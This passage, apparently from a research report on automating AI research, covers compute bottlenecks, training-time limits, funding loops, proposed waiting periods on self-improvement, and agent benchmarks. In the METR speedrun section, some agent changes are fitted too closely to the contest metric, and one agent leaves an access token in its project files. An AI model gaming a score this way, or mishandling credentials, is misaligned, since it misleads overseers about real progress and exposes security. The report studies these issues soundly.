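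The result reverses because the price of experimenting moved in opposite directions under the two definitions. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs become a hundred times bigger, an experiment of a fixed size costs a tenth as much, but one that grows in proportion to the largest runs costs ten times as much. Over the period, near-frontier experiments became more expensive even relative to wages. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute rather than people, as one would expect if people could not easily replace those experiments.

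Both estimates held up in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. With data from DeepMind alone, where the wage figures are best, σ was 2.30 in the baseline and about zero in the alternative. However, a different way of calculating the price of compute lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively unchanged, but strictly speaking it is a qualitative change, because an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be over 300 times the original effort.

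A statistical argument favors the alternative version. If the baseline were right, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell sharply. However, the data behind the alternative are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at each company, although they were trying to learn how companies adjusted that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the alternative estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

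Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with frontier training runs.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Newer figures suggest that one third was far too low, at least in comparison with the training runs of released models. Epoch AI used documents that OpenAI showed to investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It estimated that roughly $500 million of this went into the final training runs of released models, based on details such as the number of chips and the length of each run. That left about nine times as much for other research and development.

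*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds a fourth case, the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open Olmo models. It reports the chip time used for Olmo 3, so its figures do not depend on guesses about prices.

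| Developer | Compute for research and development | Share in final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

At the companies, the remainder also covers generating training data and training models that were never released, so not all of it is experiment compute in the strict sense. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while someone fixes a bug, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the money.

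For Olmo 3, development compute went to searches for good settings, comparisons of designs and data, and failed runs. Development's share of compute was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, and above 91% in every stage of post-training. An earlier generation of Olmo models, built mostly through pretraining, used about as much compute for development as for the final runs, while Olmo 3 used more than four times as much for development as for its final runs. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra stages, each of which requires its own experiments.

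If the ratio of research to training compute rose over time, as it did for Olmo, it could bias both of Whitfill and Wu's results. A wrong but steady ratio would not bias them, because the error would be absorbed into the constant in their equation.

High spending on experiments shows that laboratories value them, but not how many they could do without. Better researchers might avoid many of the failed runs and broad searches. Laboratories would gain less by moving chips from final training runs to experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for the rest of its research.

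### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the most detailed reply to the bottleneck argument. It responds to researchers at Epoch AI who took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. With equal weights, that figure would limit AI research to about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a laboratory had. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between roughly 2 and 100 times the current speed.

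Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these figures. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. The figures also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was six times. Elasticities also tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around the more plentiful input. This may take decades in a factory, but fast AI researchers might do it in weeks.

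These are good reasons to doubt a ceiling of six, but they don't show where the true ceiling is. That depends on what researchers can do to save compute.

Choosing experiments better can save compute. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an automated research system that plans which directions to pursue made 112 research attempts across six tasks. A comparison system without this planning made 158 and got no better results. Planning took 38% of the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It replaced some experiments, but a 29% reduction in attempts is small compared with the tenfold or hundredfold savings that a large speed-up on fixed hardware would require. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. The system under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out. It has 40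 hours on a single chip to reach the best score it can, so a poorly chosen experiment leaves less time for the others.

Researchers can also catch bugs before a run starts and stop unpromising runs early. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers mentioned both when discussing what abundant AI labour could do with limited compute. They thought progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed their uncertainty. The upper end of that range is above the ceiling implied by the manufacturing study.

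Smaller experiments could save much more computing power. If a team can learn from a run a thousandth of the full size, it can test a thousand ideas with the computing power of one full-size run. But this gain happens only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the constant for extrapolating from small runs has no effect on whether an intelligence explosion occurs, as long as it doesn't change. To keep easing the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones. The method also fails for improvements that help only in larger models, because researchers would wrongly reject them after a small test.

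In principle, thinking could replace experiments altogether. Forethought gives the example of an unlimited number of AI researchers who simulate an experiment by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads. This would be extremely wasteful in practice, since the researchers themselves run on chips, but the example challenges the formula's implication that a ceiling exists even with infinite labour.

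A more practical reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can train twice as many experimental models of a given capability on the same chips. Research would then increase the supply of both AI labour and experiments, so no essential input would stay fixed.

A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are *near-frontier* ones, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Better algorithms make a test run of that size more powerful, but they improve the full-size model just as much, so the gap between the two stays the same.

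Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the preceding decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet Forethought sees no sign of a slowdown. This counts heavily, but not decisively, against an elasticity near zero. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a constant rate of progress quite weak, and the leading companies may have kept up their own number of large experiments by acquiring a growing share of the world's chips.

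Forethought also disputes the idea that the scarcest input limits research progress. There may be several routes to better AI, including some that need few large experiments, such as improving the software around a finished model. Researchers would then move to whichever route makes the best use of abundant labour. This would help only while that route kept yielding large gains.

Forethought concludes that σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore not slow an explosion much in its early stages. This somewhat understates the bottleneck. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour, which Forethought counts as early, raises research effort about 32-fold if σ is 1 but only tenfold if it is 0.83. With 100,000 times the labour, the figures are about 316 and 20.

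The note's overall estimate is a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### A direct test

Historical data on four companies will probably not settle how much compute limits research, because wages, chip prices and training runs all changed at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose an experiment that randomly assigns researchers different compute budgets. If those with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, compute would be a weak bottleneck. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations have enough compute to run this second test at the scale of a frontier training run.

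Nobody appears to have published such a trial. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed one among the data they would like to see, with both staff and compute assigned at random. They noted that it would be expensive and suggested using AI systems as the researchers instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

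A survey that asks managers about doubling labour might not reveal much about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell these outcomes apart. Ten times the labour would multiply effort by 1.8 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, a difference that is hard to miss. Increases of that size are more practical with AI labour, since running ten times as many agents is much easier than hiring ten times as many people.

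*RSIGym* (2026) already provides a suitable setting for such tests. It gives an agent a budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, deducts each use, and stops any training run that exhausts the budget. Experimenters can change only the size of the budget and see how the agent's results change. To measure σ, they would also have to vary the amount of AI labour separately, for instance by changing the number of agents. The results would still apply directly only to small models.

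### AI researchers and experiments on the same chips

AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so the amount of compute for experiments is not fixed, although it has been treated as fixed so far. A laboratory has to decide how to divide its chips between the two, and the best division depends on σ.

Suppose again that the weights are equal and that the laboratory starts by giving half its research chips to AI researchers and half to experiments. Algorithms then improve so that each chip can run 100 times as many AI researchers. If σ is 2, the laboratory gets the most research by giving AI researchers 99% of the chips. If σ is 1, the even split remains best. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory should cut the researchers' share to about 9%, since it now has plenty of researchers and too few experiments.

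Moving chips in this way eases the bottleneck but does not remove it. With σ at 0.5, research effort can at most double in the simple version of the argument, which keeps the split fixed. If the laboratory can move nearly all its chips to experiments as its researchers need fewer of them, the limit rises to four times the original effort.

Economic models of AI research often leave out how compute is divided between automated researchers and experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves the division to future work. Laboratories do not publish how they divide their own compute.

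The closest available figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of that model, which reports that AI coding's share of research compute rose 100-fold over six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and could have ended anywhere from a few percent to most of the total. The company's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold over the same period.

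In the worked example, a rising share of computing power for AI researchers would suggest that they can replace experiments. OpenAI's figure does not support that conclusion, because the share would also rise if models had only become good enough to take over coding from people. OpenAI notes that these numbers measure adoption, not research progress. But coding agents used a negligible part of the research chips at the start of 2026, and they may now be taking a noticeable part of what experiments could use.

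## Training time, model size and the supply of chips

Even a laboratory with plenty of good ideas and enough chips to test them must build a new model before its automated researchers gain much from a better training method. This requires a final training run, post-training and testing. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that the training run alone takes about three months for a leading model, with one to two years between frontier releases.

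Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because training is a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. More chips can share the work within a step, but the steps must still run in order. Post-training adds further rounds, and testing can take time for reasons unrelated to computing, such as people having to read the results. Research continues during training and testing, but a better training method found in the second week of a run usually has to wait for the next run.

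### Why training time slows a surge without stopping it

Eth and Davidson think training time would slow a surge in software progress but not prevent it. Forethought's note works out the argument from the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. Its rough central estimate, ignoring training time, is five doublings (a total elasticity of 1.2), though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

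Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also requires halving the training time. A laboratory can do that by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which takes half as long on the same chips. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.2, where the first doubling took six months, the time to reach infinity would rise from about 46 months to 55. The effect is much larger if progress would otherwise have accelerated very fast. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, two are needed once training time is included.

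This argument requires every stage of the cycle to get shorter. If post-training, testing and approval take a month however good the algorithms are, the researchers are always at least a month behind the latest discoveries. Progress can't reach infinity in a finite time, because each month's work comes from researchers of finite ability, but it can still accelerate. If each monthly generation brings 1.2 times as many doublings of efficiency as the last, the tenth brings about five times as many as the first.

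Forethought also simulated a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still lasts 100 days and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. One version applies each improvement immediately. The other uses half the compute to search for better algorithms and half to keep training the existing model with the latest ones. Continued training avoids starting from scratch, but the model already has a large amount of earlier training, so its total grows more slowly than the algorithms improve. After 60 days, each new calculation is worth four times as much as at the start, but the model's total effective training has grown by only about 60%.

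| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The times run from full automation until the equations reach infinity. If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the surge last more than three times as long, compared with 20% longer in the simpler argument. The simpler argument assumes that laboratories shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so runs are already short by the time research is ten times faster. The effect of training time therefore depends on how suddenly automation arrives.

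The "no retraining" column is relevant because some improvements work on a finished model. These include better prompts, better tools and quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that it takes less compute to run. Fine-tuning may also count. A real laboratory would combine these with new training runs, so it would fall somewhere between the columns. Its position depends on how much people or AI systems can improve one trained model before they need another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also suggests repeated post-training as a way around long runs, but finds no direct evidence on how much time-intensive processes limit progress.

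### Gains that appear only in large models

Using more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs works only if those algorithms still help when a run uses less compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important algorithmic improvements of the past decade helped large models much more than small ones. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

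Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system at a time. They measured how much more compute a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, needed to predict text equally well without each component. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, but the combined changes delivered only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for three changes they had not tested, including better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

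They then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and compared Transformers with the older LSTM, which reads text one unit at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. At the scale of 2017's training runs, the trend implies about 77 times as much. In contrast, the refinements developers have added to the Transformer since 2017 improved efficiency by about the same factor at every size.

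A second change also mattered more in larger models. Guidelines from 2020 told developers to spend too much of their extra compute on bigger models and too little on more data, and new guidelines in 2022 corrected the balance. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit mathematically instead of measuring it. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, their results are:

| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
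|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6 times |
| All of these together | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. For training runs with about a millionth of the compute, the total gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would bring a 32-fold improvement in ten years.

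The 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the tiny models tested, and they depend heavily on the exact slope of the LSTM trend. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so the true gap between the two could be smaller. The study leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and excludes everything after 2023, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. It is still good evidence that a few inventions produced most of the measured progress, and that much of their value came from growth in compute.

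This makes historical efficiency trends a doubtful guide to research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a laboratory invents nothing for years but keeps training larger Transformers. Its models would seem to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM of the same compute, but nothing when compared with an earlier Transformer design. If part of the recorded progress came from scaling in this way, the same research without new chips would have achieved less. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that some analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting this error makes an explosion look more likely.

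An extreme example shows how a shortage of training compute could stop the loop. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by training compute, T, to get capability, C, so either can grow without limit. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a toy rule:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 lifts C from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 100 adds nothing, because the better algorithms need more compute than the laboratory has. If the laboratory then doubles its compute to 20, capability rises to 400. Under this rule, efficiency gains stop adding capability once A passes T, and the loop stops no matter how productive the researchers are. The real relationship is surely less abrupt, but automated researchers could still accumulate excellent algorithms that need bigger computers than they have. A shortage of compute would also make such algorithms harder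 to discover, since small tests can miss them.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for anything else. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong incentive to find methods that get more out of small runs, as some academic groups already do. Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, because they tested components that had become standard in modern Transformers. They would have missed any technique that large laboratories ignored because it worked only in small models. But the reply holds only if enough such techniques exist, and nobody has shown that they do.

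### The slower loop through money

A laboratory that needs more chips can try to pay for them by building better models, which bring in revenue and attract investors. It then spends the money on chips and data to train even better models. This loop can speed up progress even if the algorithms never change, because a larger training run raises capability by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues add it to their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Their earlier condition required one loop, in which efficiency raises capability and capability speeds up research, to have a strength above one. When money is included, the sum of three terms has to exceed one:

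- the strength of that original loop
- effect of capability on the budget × effect of training compute and data on capability
- effect of capability on the budget × effect of experiment and inference compute on research × effect of efficiency on capability, divided by β

The second term covers money spent on the next training run. The third covers money spent on experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms. Dividing the third term by β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, makes it comparable to the original loop.

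The 2026 calibration gave the original loop a strength of about 0.6, well short of one, so its acceleration would fade. If each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised a laboratory's budget by 2%, the second term would add 0.13 and the third about 0.09, for a total of 0.82. This keeps the calibration's other values, leaves out data, and assumes that compute makes up two thirds of research effort. If each point raised the budget by 4%, the total would be about 1.03, and the extra money would make the acceleration self-sustaining.

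Nobody has measured how much model capability affects budgets. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investment pays for most of their spending. Budgets therefore depend largely on investors' expectations, which can rise faster than the models improve or collapse while the models are still improving.

A strong feedback loop can still be slow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* judges that, of the loops it compares, software probably has the shortest delay and chip production the longest. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that delays grow with project size because larger computing facilities take longer to build. Investors unsure of their returns also prefer to build in stages, waiting to see how one generation of products sells before paying for the next.

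Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by four to five times a year since 2010. Training compute can grow faster than the stock of chips only if runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer, and neither can continue indefinitely.

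Five more years of 3.3-fold annual growth would bring capacity to almost 400 times its present level. More efficient chips would supply some of the increase, but the rest would require far more electricity and capital. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and general economic growth as possible limits. If AI raises productivity too slowly, the economy may be unable to finance the next increase in capacity, which they describe as running out of GDP.

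Local opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects canceled over three years were worth $85 billion in total, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Capacity is still doubling every seven months despite these cancellations. They matter more if the toy rule is roughly correct, because progress would then depend on the speed of construction.

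Money can buy data as well as chips. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that laboratories use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, doubts that spending can remove the data shortage within months.

### Waiting on purpose

A laboratory can also choose to lengthen the cycle. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlined legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The central passage, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), would bar a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using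 a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later extend the period substantially.

The proposed waiting period is meant to let AI help with research while preventing each new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Amodei sees no problem with using models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which companies have done for years. But Amodei thinks a fully closed loop that people no longer understand would be dangerous and is possible in the near future.

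Better algorithms can shorten a training run but not a legally required waiting period. As in the example of a fixed month for testing, the waiting period sets a minimum time between generations, but each generation can still bring a larger improvement than the last.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate the effects of applying the 60-to-90-day rule to every improvement in a company's models from January 2027. He estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The later milestone presumably moves more because progress is faster by then, so researchers lose more by working with an older model. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a model of events that have not happened.

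Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future models. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout a period of rapid progress. In the forecasting model, the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research on algorithms continues during the postponement, so the later run can use its results.

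How much a wait helps also depends on what people do with the time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, the training delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work is useful, but it doesn't show that a few weeks are enough to understand a much more capable model.

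Several critics think waiting periods of 14 days are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland welcomes the idea of waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Lifland thinks making the risks very small requires many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

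The opposite objection is that even a short wait helps rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models. If a law made every American company wait, none would lose ground to another by waiting, but they could all still lose ground to China. Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Others doubt companies would slow down at all. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*,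 a critic named Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance there will be a slowdown" and named Elon Musk as someone who would never agree to one.

A waiting period must also define what counts as a new model. Lifland's estimate for the 60-to-90-day rule "generously" assumes the rule covers every incremental improvement, but the proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that used repeated post-training to improve its model a little every week might never trigger the wait.

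## Tools, data and tests for automated research

An automated researcher with chips and time can do little unless it can start a training job, recover when the job crashes, and tell whether a change has helped. In a laboratory, staff and internal software handle much of this. An agent needs equivalent tools that it can operate through code, as well as training data and a test that separates better results from worse ones.

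### The working environment

*Scientist World* (2026) describes a system in which agents reproduce published AI research. The agents' instructions repeatedly cover job submission, progress logging, version control and workspace layout. Job submission puts an experiment in the queue for chips. Version control keeps earlier states of the code, so an agent can undo a change that made things worse, and the log shows which changes it has already tried.

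Better tools change how agents work. In its July study of how well agents could speed up NanoGPT's training, METR (2026) gave each agent 32 chips and let it run several experiments at once while it did other things. Agents in earlier trials had a single machine and spent more time waiting. With the new tools, agents used up their inference budget roughly twice as fast, and METR had the impression that their experiments became slightly more ambitious.

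In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a cloud computer, rented chips, web access and an email account, and let them check at any point how much money and time they had left. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the fault and fixed it. It could not fix a bug in OpenClaw, the software that connected the model to its tools, so the researchers wrote a patch that restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files. One run needed 14 restarts, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time.

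Apart from that bug, the agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the 11 who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. A lack of tools is therefore unlikely to hold back automated research for long, at least on projects of this size. Neither study involved a training run across thousands of chips, where a fault can be far more expensive. Access also carries risks. For example, one agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among its project's files.

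### From a proposed change to an accepted one

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, automatically searches for improvements to code. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write a second program that scores the result. A language model proposes changes, the scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. People don't have to review the intermediate versions, but they decide at the end whether to use the best one.

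Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used in training its Gemini models by 23% on average, and that total training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. A 23% speedup would then cut the kernel's running time by about 19%, or about 1% of total training time, and even reducing its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

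A 1% saving is still worth $5 million a year to a company that spends $500 million a year on final training runs, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024. But the 2026 calibration assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Reaching that pace would take about 110 gains of 1% a year, or two a week.

A faster kernel also can improve AlphaEvolve's own search only through whatever it contributes to the next Gemini model. The feedback is more direct in the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps a branching archive of the agents it has produced. Scores on two programming tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot, determine which agents it keeps. Its designers reported that the score on SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%. Modifying an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also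 be better at improving agents. However, the loop improved only the harness, while the underlying language model and parts of the search process never changed.

Some systems from 2026 try to improve model training, using models small enough to train in minutes or hours. Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the edits that improve its score. Karpathy reported that in about two days it found some 20 changes that also helped a model twice as deep. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Weco's AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. An outer loop tests each change on separate benchmarks, so a change that helps on only one task is less likely to be kept.

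| System | What it changes | What decides whether a change stays |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | algorithms and code | an automatic test written for each problem |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | its own code | scores on two programming benchmarks |
| Autoresearch | training code for a small model | prediction error or efficiency after a short run |
| AIDE2 | tools and instructions for experiments | scores on separate benchmarks |

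People chose the score in all four cases.

### What agents achieve with a research budget

METR (2026) argued in April that public contests such as the NanoGPT "speedrun" are useful evidence because they let researchers compare agents with years of human progress. The company Prime Intellect has reported that its agents beat a human baseline on the speedrun. But people are more likely to publish successes than failures, and a single success doesn't show how much human work it is equivalent to.

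METR's July study tried to estimate agents' "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent does. An agent achieves more than people would below that budget and less above it. METR had six models start from a March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on inference and experiments.

The maintainer of the contest, who reviews proposed changes, called one of GPT-5.5's the "coolest" of the batch. Its path to approval shows where people step in:

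1. The rules of the contest fix the hardware, the text that the model trains on and the prediction error it has to reach. Everything else is open.
2. GPT-5.5 used its training logs to measure how long each step took, then rewrote the part of the program that feeds text to the chips.
3. Training times vary by chance, so METR had told the agents to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm promising ones with eight.
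4. After the agents had finished, METR's staff ran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 more times.
5. The maintainer judged that the change was good enough to include. It saved an estimated 0.4%, or about a third of a second.

People took part at the start and end of this process, and their checks at the end made a large difference. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the tests. An agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast only by chance. Other changes still produced gains when the tests were repeated but did not satisfy the maintainer. For instance, GPT-5.5 made the program stop updating part of the network once the error came within about 0.001 of the target, which the maintainer considered too closely fitted to the contest. Changes that the maintainer would accept accounted for only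 about 60% of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5.

Before that deduction, Opus 4.8's final solution was about 1.5% faster than the March record and GPT-5.5's was about 1% faster. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. Both are small compared with the labour that people had put into the contest over two years, which METR valued at about $250,000. The horizons depend heavily on how much it costs people to achieve the same gains. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of the estimated $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

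Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Two prolific human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". METR thinks a less wasteful set-up would make the agents cheaper to run but would probably not raise the best speed they reach. On this task, the agents had plenty of experiments but too few good ideas, contrary to the compute bottleneck argument. However, the model trains in under two minutes, so experimenting on it is unusually cheap.

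An agent that outdoes a person for $1,000 will not produce twice the gain if it is run twice. The "apple-picking" model, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, explains why. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree, of which agents can reach only certain kinds. The first run picks most of those at low cost, leaving few for the second. The model predicts that agents will do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, as they did in this study. It also predicts that earlier work by agents will reduce what later agents find, but that earlier work by people will not change how agents compare with people. The March record already included some improvements made by AI, so the study may have underestimated what agents can do from a starting point without them.

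If the model is right, a laboratory gets a burst of easy gains from each new generation of agents. The bursts continue only if each generation can find kinds of improvement that the last one couldn't.

### Improving only what the loop can measure

An automated research loop keeps a change when the score goes up. Anything that doesn't affect the score can improve only by luck or as a side effect, and the loop won't correct it if it gets worse. So if a laboratory can't score what it wants from its next model, the loop will improve whatever the score does measure.

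A narrow test can still lead to broad gains. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters, was invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, and many developers have since adopted it. Karpathy's 20 changes also carried over to a larger model. How far the gains spread depends on how closely the test resembles the real goal, which somebody has to check. The NanoGPT maintainer thought that the agents' changes, mostly small adjustments to settings, were "less useful for helping out on other models" than typical human contributions.

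The distinction that Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow capability, which feeds back into research, and broad capability makes this more exact. Call the percentage gain in broad capability from 1% more algorithmic efficiency the "pass-through". Broad capability then accelerates only if:

total elasticity + percentage change in the pass-through per 1% of efficiency > 1

If the pass-through is constant, the second term is zero and broad capability accelerates whenever algorithms do. If the pass-through shrinks, growth in broad capability can slow even while algorithms accelerate. For example, with a total elasticity of 1.2, the growth rate of efficiency rises by about 15% with each doubling. If the pass-through falls by 20% over the same doubling, the growth rate of broad capability is multiplied by 1.15 × 0.8, or 0.92, which is a drop of 8%.

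A shortage of data for broad skills, such as records of how business decisions turned out years later, could shrink the pass-through. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI will surpass people at optimising algorithms before it surpasses them in other practical work, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, but they call this clean division a strong simplification. A "narrow" acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and would affect the real economy unevenly. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

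If AI research also requires judging which questions are worth asking and what would count as an answer, then research includes some tasks that need only narrow capability and others that need broad capability.

### Research questions without a score

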